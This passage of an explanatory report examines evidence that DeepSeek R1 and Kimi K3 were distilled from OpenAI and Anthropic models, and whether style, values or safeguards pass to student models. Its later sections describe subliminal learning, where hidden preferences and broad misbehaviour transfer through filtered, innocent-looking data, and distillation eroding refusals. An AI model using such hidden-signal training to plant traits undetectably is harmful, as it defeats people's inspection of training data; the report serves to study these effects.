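In the test of special characters, R1's preference for o1's answers depended heavily on o1's unusual symbols, with a gap of 0.937 (95% confidence interval 0.746 to 1.141). That is about 13 times the largest gap among the four student models that the researchers themselves had trained on o1's answers.

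A gap this large is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but the choice of reference model may account for much of it. The known students differed from their references only by the distillation, whereas R1 differs from DeepSeek-MoE-16B-Base in size, pretraining data and all later training. For GPT-OSS-120B, using a more distant reference more than doubled the gap. R1 could also have learned the symbols from web pages that contained OpenAI's answers, or from mathematical text in general.

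Rawat and colleagues warn against drawing definite conclusions from these findings. R1 was trained in several stages, unlike the simple case on which they validated the method. An independent replication would be especially useful because OpenAI has links to the project.

### What each kind of evidence could show

Account records could show the most about whether DeepSeek took OpenAI's answers, and style labels the least:

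| Evidence | What a strong result could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's account records | DeepSeek collected answers, how many and when | Whether it trained a particular model on them |
| Likelihoods, with a close reference model | A particular stage of training moved R1 towards OpenAI's answers | Whether the text came from OpenAI directly |
| Style labels | R1 writes more like OpenAI's models than like the other families on the list | What caused the resemblance |

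Anyone can repeat a style test, but OpenAI's records are more important evidence, and outsiders have to take the company's word for what they contain. The same is true of Anthropic, which accused DeepSeek in the same month as OpenAI's memo. Both companies compete with DeepSeek and were making a case to American policymakers. That is a reason to have their records checked independently, but it doesn't make the accusations false.

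OpenAI's best case starts with the Copyleaks system, which assigned three quarters of R1's texts to OpenAI, far more than for any other unfamiliar model in the study. R1 also has a strong preference for o1's unusual characters. DeepSeek admits that its pretraining data included OpenAI's answers, and its denials don't cover the non-reasoning examples it reused from V3's post-training. Those examples are a likely source of R1's style, since post-training seems to add much of a model's fingerprint. If OpenAI's records also show that DeepSeek collected large numbers of answers before January 2025, deliberate distillation would be the most natural explanation.

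DeepSeek's strongest defense is that everything outsiders have measured could have an innocent explanation. It has acknowledged a way that R1 could have picked up OpenAI's style without anyone at DeepSeek querying ChatGPT. R1-Zero learned to reason well without example answers, and other laboratories have succeeded with similar methods. The style test failed to detect a model whose developer openly says it was trained on GPT-4o's outputs, and the likelihood test used a reference model too distant to isolate the effects of DeepSeek's post-training.

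The two cases are partly compatible. R1 could have learned most of its reasoning through reinforcement learning and much of its conversational style from OpenAI's text. DeepSeek's denial about reasoning examples would then be true, and Copyleaks would still be right about the resemblance. But the resemblance would be poor evidence for the more serious charge that DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning ability.

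A better reference model could help separate these possibilities. R1-Zero shares R1's pretraining and also reasons at length, but it wasn't trained on the example answers DeepSeek used for R1. If R1 predicted o1's or GPT-4o's answers much better than R1-Zero did, with no similar advantage for other companies' models, the examples would be the likely source of the resemblance to OpenAI's models. That still wouldn't show that DeepSeek had collected OpenAI's answers to make the examples, because V3 helped write them and may have passed on patterns it had already learned from OpenAI's text.

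## Whether Kimi K3 was trained on Claude

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026, and within days users reported that K3 had introduced itself as Anthropic's Claude. These reports started the dispute, whereas much of the public evidence against DeepSeek had concerned style. Anthropic later published figures from its usage records to support its side.

### The accusation and the timing argument

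K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. In Moonshot's own tests, it mostly beat Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Willison's *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026). On 18 July, a user named Denise Wu posted a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Wu advised people to take it "with a grain of salt", according to the Korean news site Whytimes, but the screenshot spread quickly. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that users had noticed an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, calling itself Claude in January.

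On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. The accusation named Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several AI experts replied that the administration had given no evidence and that copyright doesn't cover a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The second objection concerns whether distillation is theft, not whether it happened.

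Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July.

Xian's starting date is wrong. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it on 12 June because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have started collecting Fable's answers about five weeks before K3's launch, although Fable was available for only about 18 days of that time.

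Even with the right dates, nobody could have pretrained a model of K3's size on Fable's answers in five weeks. But post-training can come last, and Rawat and colleagues' experiments showed that it can need little text. The timing makes it very unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable, but it doesn't rule out a late round of training on Fable's answers.

The timing does not rebut the claim that Kimi K3 was distilled from older Claude models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the June order did not affect access to the company's other models.

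Some people who suspected distillation thought it explained only part of K3's success. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, is clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who doubts that distillation can explain K3's performance. Ball works at OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot, and so had no obvious reason to flatter the model.

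Weakness in computer security would be some evidence for Fable in particular. Fable refuses many security tasks, so a model that learned from it might become good at ordinary coding but lag at finding vulnerabilities. The early results Mowshowitz collected are mixed. One tester found K3 worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of a private set of security tests, but K3 scored close to GPT-5.5 on another private test. Moonshot may also have left security tasks out of the training data, which could cause the same weakness.

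### How models come to give the wrong name

*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026) asked K3 who it was ten times on 17 July, with no system prompt (a provider's or developer's instructions placed before the user's message). K3 answered "Kimi" six times and "Claude" four times. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of "Claude" answers is wide, from 17% to 69%. By 20 July, K3 answered "Kimi" in all ten runs of the same test, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 runs across four conditions. The researchers suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

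A wrong name doesn't prove distillation, because many models, including Claude, misname themselves at least occasionally. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a survey that put 32 questions, in English and Chinese, to each of 102 models. More than a third of the models named a different one at least once. The highest rate of misnaming was 77%, for a version of DeepSeek V3.2, followed by 39% for Kimi K2.5. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its name as "ChatGPT" and its developer as "DeepSeek".

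An occasional wrong name is therefore very weak evidence. Frequent misnaming is rarer, since only four of the 102 models gave another model's name in more than 20% of their answers. But the survey can't show how often it occurs without distillation, because nobody knows which of the models learned from another company's model.

A model can learn to misidentify itself from web text alone. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers asked a base model, OLMo-3-32B, 22 questions about its identity, eight times each. It identified itself as a GPT model in 25.6% of its answers and as Claude in 4.0%. Training it on 1,000 everyday questions with human-written answers raised the GPT share to 45.5%, probably because OLMo's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and the model, having learned to respond like an assistant, often gave the name of the best-known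 one.

The researchers next trained OLMo on Claude's answers to the same kind of questions, after discarding any example that named a model or an AI company. OLMo then called itself Claude 52.8% of the time after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 2.8% after training on people's answers. Style seems to be the main cause. When the researchers rewrote Sonnet 4's answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect nearly disappeared in two of the three other models they tested. They suggest that a model learns during pretraining what Claude's writing looks like and that its writer is called "Claude".

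This experiment shows that a student can call itself Claude even if its training data never mentions the name. That answers a common objection to the distillation theory, that a careful developer would have replaced "Claude" with "Kimi" throughout the data. But the result also allows an innocent explanation. If style alone is enough to bring out the name, K3 could have started calling itself Claude after picking up a Claude-like style from web pages or a public dataset.

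A correct name doesn't rule out training on another model's answers either. Training on answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on which name OLMo gave, and some models that had already been post-trained hardly changed. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but their conclusion that direct questions about identity are weak evidence seems sound.

A model can also get the name it gives from its system prompt. Willison quotes a notice in Claude's prompt about Fable 5's release and suspension, which were too recent for Claude's training data. A provider can also use the prompt to specify a model's identity, and a prompt left over from another product could specify the wrong one. The survey excluded 25 models because the services that ran them added hidden prompts.

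Getting a model to role-play is even easier. Given the single line "You are Kimi", all six other models tested in the K3 study, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, accepted the name in every run. A screenshot may not show whether the user had asked the model to role-play, so the ten runs on 17 July are better evidence than Wu's post. K3 accepted "You are Claude" in only five of ten runs, although it had sometimes used the name unprompted.

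### Version numbers and a forbidden name

Ryan Greenblatt's tests, summarised in the K3 study, provide more specific evidence. Greenblatt wrote the opening words of an answer and had K3 continue. K3 produced dated identifiers for Claude models, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Claude models never give these identifiers for themselves, so K3 is unlikely to have learned them from Claude's ordinary descriptions of itself. They could have come from records of Claude's answers labelled with the model that wrote them.

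But these identifiers are public, and they appear in a great deal of code on the web because programmers use them to choose which Claude model their software uses. K3's training data reportedly runs to early 2026, late enough to include this one. The identifiers would be much stronger evidence if models from developers not suspected of distilling Claude failed to produce them under the same conditions. Greenblatt tested Qwen and GPT models for comparison, and neither claimed to be Claude in 48 samples. However, most of K3's claims came from a single phrasing of the question.

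Greenblatt also found that when K3's reasoning mentioned a creator to avoid naming, it mentioned OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. Moonshot may have trained K3 specifically not to call itself ChatGPT, a mistake that was once common. If so, "Claude" might simply be the name that Moonshot hadn't yet suppressed, and K3's failure to name OpenAI as its creator would be weak evidence about whether it learned from OpenAI's models.

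### Whether K3 writes like Claude

The evidence on K3's style conflicts. Desai and colleagues' detectors attributed most of its texts to Claude, though they often did the same with other openly released models. The K3 study counted a few habits in answers to scenarios that tempt a model to lie, and there K3 was often closer to GPT-5.2. The table shows the share of answers (in %) that contained each one:

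| Habit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opening such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88 | 0 | 11 |
| "Genuinely" | 92 | 37 | 56 |
| "I appreciate" | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Em dash | 0 | 92 | 95 |

The researchers chose these habits by hand and call the analysis exploratory. The scenarios are also unusual, and K3 could resemble Claude in essays or stories but not when refusing to lie. A comparison with Claude Opus would be more useful than one with Sonnet, because Opus is the model Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling.

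### What Anthropic says it saw

When Anthropic accused three companies in February, it attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. It said these targeted coding, data analysis, the use of software tools and computer vision, and that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, accuses seven Chinese companies and gives much larger numbers:

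| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
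| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | – |
| SenseTime | – | No figure | – |

The periods differ too much for a ranking. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

None of these figures shows that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot extracted Claude's written reasoning from saved exchanges to train its models, but doesn't explain how it knows what Moonshot did with the text. It names the versions of Alibaba's Qwen that it believes learned from Claude (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7), but no version of Kimi. Some of the 23 million exchanges must have come too late to train K3, since they run to the end of July and K3 launched in mid-July. The February exchanges fit K3's development better, though Moonshot could have used them for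 K2.5 or another earlier model.

Anthropic's account also doesn't support Kratsios's claim that Moonshot distilled Fable. It says that the campaigns it attributed to specific companies targeted Opus-class models, and that the only distillation case involving Fable was Zhipu's. Zhipu gave up on Fable because its safeguards got in the way. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot distilled Claude, but nothing Anthropic has published shows that it distilled Fable, so the argument over Xian's 15 days may have been about the wrong model.

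Anthropic is as much an interested party here as in its dispute with DeepSeek, and it chose which cases to publish and how to describe them. However, it didn't endorse the accusation about its most valuable public model, even though doing so would have helped it. That makes the rest of its account somewhat more credible, but doesn't replace an outside check of the records.

### Answers that Claude may have written

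In its September report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. This allegation affects how to interpret every test of K3's style. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, most of which went to Opus. It makes the same accusation against DeepSeek. It found no sign that Xiaomi's customers received Claude's answers, and alleges only that the company replayed their conversations through Claude to make training data.

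If this is true, an answer from "Kimi" could match Claude's style because Claude wrote it. A source-attribution test would then be correct to name Claude, but an investigator would be wrong to treat the result as a sign of distillation. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot saved at least some of the forwarded exchanges for training, but the style of a forwarded answer is evidence only that Claude wrote it, not that Kimi was trained on it.

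Routing could also explain why K3 called itself Claude on 17 July and had stopped by 20 July. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, so the researchers had to use Moonshot's own service. If that service forwarded some of their ten questions to Claude, then Claude was giving its own name, and the change three days later might mean only that the forwarding had stopped.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Anthropic doesn't say when the ten-day period was or which Kimi model customers had requested, so the forwarding may have happened before K3 existed. In the style comparison, 95% of K3's answers contained an em dash, while none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's did. Sonnet therefore probably wrote no more than about 5% of K3's answers, although Opus may use dashes more often. Greenblatt's identifiers are also evidence against the explanation, because real Claude models don't identify themselves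 that way.

The 300,000 requests are a little over 1% of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, though there may have been other periods of forwarding. More importantly, nobody outside Moonshot knows what share of Kimi's traffic those requests represent. An investigator would need that share to estimate the probability that Claude wrote a particular answer.

### What governments have said and what outsiders can check

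According to a 9 September headline in the Chinese business publication Caixin, US intelligence agencies and the FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation. The accusations may not independently confirm Anthropic's claims. Anthropic shares its findings on distillation with the authorities, so the agencies could have relied partly on the same records.

China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026). The denial covers Chinese models in general. Neither the denial nor Xian's joke about the 15 days explains what Moonshot trained K3 on. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that at launch the company had disclosed neither its training datasets nor its methods.

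Anthropic has published totals and descriptions, but not the account records behind them. Moonshot has released K3's weights, as Willison reported on 27 July. These are more useful to investigators because anyone with enough hardware can now run K3 without going through Moonshot's servers. If K3 still calls itself Claude or sounds like Claude when run elsewhere, the reason can't be that Moonshot is forwarding prompts to Claude.

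The weights also make a likelihood test possible, but choosing a reference model is difficult. K2.5 is a natural candidate, but it was already calling itself Claude in January. If it also learned from Claude, it would be a poor reference, as Jang and colleagues' tests on R1's descendants showed. The original K2, from July 2025, is less likely to have this problem but differs more from K3 in other ways.

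Anthropic could help arrange a better test. It has the answers it believes Moonshot collected, and it could generate new answers to the same prompts with the same versions of Claude. An independent auditor could then measure how well K3 predicts each set. Both sets would have the same style and subject matter, so a general resemblance to Claude would affect them equally. If K3 predicted the collected answers noticeably better, the best explanation would be that Moonshot had trained it on them. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because Moonshot might have trained K3 on each answer only once, or used the answers for a different model.

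## Whether a shared style shows shared values

A model's values include its opinions, the requests it refuses and the choices it makes when goals conflict. Before concluding from Kimi K3's style that it shares Claude's values, an investigator would have to establish four things, and each needs different evidence:

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The two models' styles match | A test with a known error rate on unrelated models of about the same age |
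| The match comes from training on the teacher's outputs | A close earlier version of the student, a planted fingerprint or account records, and a way to rule out shared data |
| That training moved the student's values towards the teacher's | The student's values before and after training, and those of a second student that learned from a different teacher |
| The values did not come from elsewhere | The values of the base model, and of the student after each later stage of training |

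A style match is evidence of distillation, but it may say almost nothing about whether the student also took on the teacher's values. Suppose that 95% of students that took on their teacher's values match its style, and so do 90% of students that didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so among models already known to be students, a match would hardly change the odds that the values were copied. A match would be informative only if students that copied more of the style also tended to copy more of the values.

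An investigator who can query a model can measure its values directly. Style matters mainly for explaining where those values came from.

### Subliminal learning

A model can pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated text. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy never saw the system prompt, yet it chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

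More serious traits passed in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher model to misbehave broadly, then removed numbers with negative associations from the sequences it generated. A student trained on the filtered sequences still learned to misbehave.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment. The researchers trained each student on 10,000 answers and compared it with a control student, which had learned from the same model without the system prompt. The effect varied with the model and the trait. One Qwen student whose teacher favoured Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and Ministral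 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a trait-carrying teacher's number sequences from the control's. Its AUC was 0.53, where guessing would give 0.5. A difference this small might still be detectable over thousands of sequences, but nobody reading the data would notice it.

Training on ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model to another. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals. They used a second model to discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. When the animal was the dolphin, a fresh copy trained on the paraphrases preferred dolphins 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on an ordinary model's paraphrases. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves,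 and not statistically significant for owls.

They then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults about dolphins, such as one calling them "vicious bullies". The student still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points, so someone who looked for opinions in the training data would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

In these experiments, the teacher and student are the same model with different instructions, so they write alike from the start. A style test would show a match whether or not the preference had passed to the student.

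### Why a shared base model matters

How can a list of numbers carry a love of owls? Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace it to the model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes as it processes text. They measured how the system prompt changes them:

teacher's shift = average activations with the trait prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt

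Adding such a shift to a model's activations, a technique called steering, can make the model express the preference without any prompt. The shift also slightly changes how likely the model is to write each number. When a copy of the model trains on those numbers, it learns a similar shift and, with it, the preference. Undoing the shift in the trained copy removed more than half of the preference.

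The explanation also predicts which preferences will not transfer from teacher to student. Steering Qwen towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs had no effect on its stated favourites, and neither did training it on numbers generated by teacher models that favoured those animals.

Another model represents owls differently, so the same numbers push it towards something else. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo towards various traits, it became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written while it had those traits. Anthropic has never released Claude's weights, and K3 presumably started from different ones, so hidden signals of this kind probably did not carry Claude's values to K3.

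Even between copies of one model, the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared in open models when they trained all the weights instead of a small LoRA update. It also depended on the system prompt. With the best update size, a Qwen student of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues couldn't explain the stronger evidence from OpenAI's models in the same way, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

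The student's traits may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) covers 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, and reports that students often gained more preference for a related trait than for the teacher's own. Students can also acquire a weaker version of the teacher's trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on numbers showed 13% to 46% of their teacher's shift towards a trait when they processed unrelated images.

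### Values that pass between different models

In commercial distillation, the student usually trains on the teacher's ordinary answers and has a different base model. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether values can pass from teacher to student under those conditions. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B by training it on 22 scenarios with opposite endings. One version learned to accept a risk of harm to people to reach a goal, and the other learned to avoid that risk.

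Both versions and the original Qwen3-32B then answered the same science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on the correct answers. The training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model acting as a manager must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The table shows how often (in %) the teachers and two of the students avoided the harm:

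| | Harm-avoiding version | Original version | Harm-accepting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (Qwen3-32B) | 56.3 | 50.6 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B student | 58.7 | 45.6 | 31.0 |
| Granite 4.1 8B student | 51.5 | 44.7 | 28.1 |

The gap was 31 points between the two extreme teachers, 28 between their Qwen students, and 23 between their Granite students. Granite is the better test because it comes from IBM, while the Qwen student shares a developer with the teacher. A third student, Ministral 8B, moved in the same direction, but by less. Ministral hardly responded to number sequences in Zurich, so resistance to one kind of training data doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

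When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with two versions of Mistral Small as teachers, the differences were smaller, and the Granite students hardly differed at all. They also trained the students with LoRA adapters (small updates to a model). It is unknown whether the effect would survive training all the weights, and subliminal learning in open models did not.

These results make it hard to infer values from style. The two teachers' preferred tokens differed at only about 2% of positions in an answer written by one of them, and the differences involved words as ordinary as "how", "rather" and "hold". The teachers must have written in nearly the same way, and their students probably did too, yet one Granite student avoided harm almost twice as often as the other. A style test could correctly identify Qwen3-32B as the source of both without detecting this difference.

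Much of the effect came from those few positions. When Tang and Yen left them out of training, the gap fell from 23 points to 10 for Granite and from 28 to 20 for Qwen. Leaving out the same number of random positions made no such difference. Tang and Yen also had other models paraphrase the teachers' answers before training. In all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often.

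Opinions on social questions can also pass from one model to another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the majority survey answers of opposing groups of Americans, divided by party, education or religion. Each version then answered 5,000 questions from each of three collections, covering common sense, general knowledge and grade-school mathematics. The researchers trained three small models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on these answers.

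They measured the students' opinions with an agreement score:

agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

A model that matches group 1 on 60 questions and group 2 on 40 scores 0.6, and one with no leaning scores 0.5. For every attribute, student model and set of questions, students scored higher when their teacher leaned towards group 1 than when it leaned towards group 2. The difference was largest when the teacher had trained on religious groups' answers, and smallest in the Qwen student. It also appeared on survey questions that the teacher's training hadn't covered.

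*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed on positive feelings about Catholicism, Stalin or Ronald Reagan between model families. Gisler and colleagues point out that the filtered text still contained some associations with the subject, so a careful reader might have found some sign of the teacher's opinion in it.

None of these experiments also measured how closely the students' style matched the teacher's. *A balloon effect* (2026) comes closest because it tracks both wording and preferences. Words such as "unpleasant" and "avoid", which came from the template of the teachers' answers, became 1.7 to 2.3 times as common in Qwen's output, whichever animal the answers concerned. When the researchers blocked the main route by which a preference for ravens or snails could pass to the students, the students' preferences shifted slightly in the opposite direction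 from their teachers'. Style and preferences can evidently behave differently in training, but this evidence is limited because a template is much cruder than a model's natural style and a favourite animal is hardly a value.

### Values from later training

Even if a student takes on a teacher's values, the student's developer can change them afterwards. Tang and Yen further trained two of their Granite students on pairs of safer and less safe answers. The student of the harm-accepting teacher then avoided harm 65.5% of the time, up from 28.1%, and the student of the original teacher rose to 72.5%. The teacher's influence remained, but the later training had a much larger effect.

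Other safety training had the opposite result. When Tang and Yen trained the same students to imitate example answers from a safety dataset, harm avoidance fell below 8%. A released model's values may therefore be weak evidence of its teacher's, because the developer's last round of training can outweigh all earlier training.

It is risky to conclude that a suspected student got a value from a teacher just because they share it. Most assistants will praise honesty and decline to help build a bomb because their developers trained them to. An unusual shared value would be better evidence, particularly if the student began to show it right after training on the teacher's answers.

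### Students that don't copy the teacher's conduct

A student model can learn much from its teacher without adopting the teacher's most conspicuous behavior, as DeepSeek's models show. DeepSeek's R1 gives stock answers or refusals to many questions about Chinese politics. *R1dacted* (2025) collects 10,030 English questions that R1 censors in this way but other companies' models answer. It also tests these questions on the six Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples, largely from R1. These student models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the questions.

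Rawat and colleagues easily recognised R1 as the teacher of these same six models. Anyone who then assumed that the models shared R1's political reticence would have been wrong about more than 99% of the questions. The count covers only stock answers and refusals, so a student model could still have picked up a milder slant.

This is probably because the training data contained few examples of censorship. The researchers tested this by adding censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and training a Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 such answers, the model censored its responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its math and science scores were largely unaffected. It also began to censor its responses on other Chinese political subjects. A student model can evidently learn this kind of behavior from very few examples, but the training data has to include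 them.

A developer can use a teacher model's outputs to train a student model to behave in ways the teacher doesn't. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from them. A model trained on those answers might sound like Claude while avoiding questions that Claude would normally answer.

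### Whether distilled models keep their safeguards

Much of this evidence fits Anthropic's claim that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A company that wants Claude's coding ability will mostly ask it about code, and has little reason to train on any refusals it receives. Some safeguards also operate outside the model, for example by blocking requests before they reach it, and a student model can't learn those from Claude's answers.

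Distillation can also damage safeguards that the student already had. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three small assistants on harmless instructions, each with a larger model from the same family as its teacher. On one benchmark, the Gemma student complied with 16% of harmful requests before training and 51% afterwards. On another, the Llama student's compliance rate rose from 12% to 40%.

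The format of the student's training text had a large effect. When the researchers removed the special markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, Gemma's figure rose only to 19% and Llama's to 30%. Gemma's figure also reached 53% after training on the same instructions with reference answers and no teacher. Fine-tuning of any kind may therefore be the main cause, more than the use of data from another model.

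Deliberately training student models to be safe doesn't always work either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became less safe after training on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, although jailbreak attempts against o1-mini itself succeeded only 3.1% of the time. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's safety reasoning were still less safe than the teacher. In *DART* (2026), a student learned to reason about when to treat demographic groups differently, but did not pick up the teacher's tendency to keep its explanations harmless.

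Tang and Yen's students showed no consistent pattern in how often they complied with harmful requests, but this adds little support for Anthropic's claim because their two teachers hardly differed in this respect. The experiment does show that a more general attitude to harm can pass from teacher to student even when the data contains no refusals. Anthropic's claim is therefore more convincing about refusals than it would be about values in general.

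The *R1dacted* experiment suggests an exception even for refusals. Adding ten refusals about Taiwan to the 1,000 reasoning examples led a student to censor its answers to 98.5% of new questions on the subject. If a developer left a few of Claude's refusals in a student's training data, the student might well learn to refuse similar requests.

There is little direct evidence about the models Anthropic had in mind. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. This is what we would expect if Anthropic's claim were true, but Moonshot may instead have chosen not to train K3 to refuse such tasks. K3's results also can't be compared with those of the American models, because the testers switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure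 their full ability. A proper test would compare K3 with a version trained without Claude's answers, which only Moonshot could make.

### A test that would separate style from values

Researchers could test directly whether style and values pass together, starting with two teacher models, A and B, whose styles and values differ measurably, and a base model unrelated to either. Both teachers would answer the same few thousand ordinary questions, and the researchers would keep only the questions that both answered correctly. A third model would then paraphrase every answer, with instructions to change the wording and layout but keep the content. This would give four sets of training data: A's answers and B's, each in original and paraphrased form.

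The researchers would train copies of the base model on each set and score each student separately on style and values. For style, a classifier trained on the teachers' text would label each of the student's answers as more like A's or B's. For values, the student would choose between fixed options in dilemmas unlike anything in its training data. The options would be fixed because a judge reading free-form answers might mistake a warm tone for a kind decision.

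Each score yields a gap between A's students and B's:

style gap = share of A's students' answers classed as A − share of B's students' answers classed as A

values gap = share of A's students' choices that match A's − share of B's students' choices that match A's

Here are four possible outcomes, with invented gaps in percentage points:

| Style gap, original | Style gap, paraphrased | Values gap, original | Values gap, paraphrased | Likely explanation |
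|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 20 | 2 | Values pass with the teacher's wording and layout |
| 80 | 10 | 20 | 18 | Values pass through something that paraphrasing leaves in place |
| 80 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Students copy the style without the values |
| 80 | 75 | 20 | 19 | The paraphrasing failed to remove the style, so the test can't separate the two |

Tang and Yen's experiment with paraphrased answers makes the 18-point outcome look more likely than the 2-point one, but they didn't check how much of the teacher's style the paraphrasing removed.

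The paraphrasing model would also act as a teacher. When Tang and Yen trained the Qwen student on paraphrases of the original teacher's answers, its harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points with Ministral as the paraphraser and rose by 18.6 points with Granite. That difference is larger than the gap between students of the two opposed teachers. The researchers should therefore use the same paraphraser for A and B, then repeat the experiment with a different paraphraser.

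They would also need several sets of answers from each teacher, because Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning varied much more between sets of generated data than between training runs on the same set. Training some students with adapters and others by updating all their weights would show whether the result applies to how large developers build their models.

An experiment with a single pair of teachers could show that models can share a style without sharing values, but not how often this happens. To find that out, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many pairs and check whether the students with the largest style gaps also had the largest values gaps. If so, an investigator could treat a strong resemblance in style as some evidence of shared values. Otherwise, the investigator would have to test the student's values directly.
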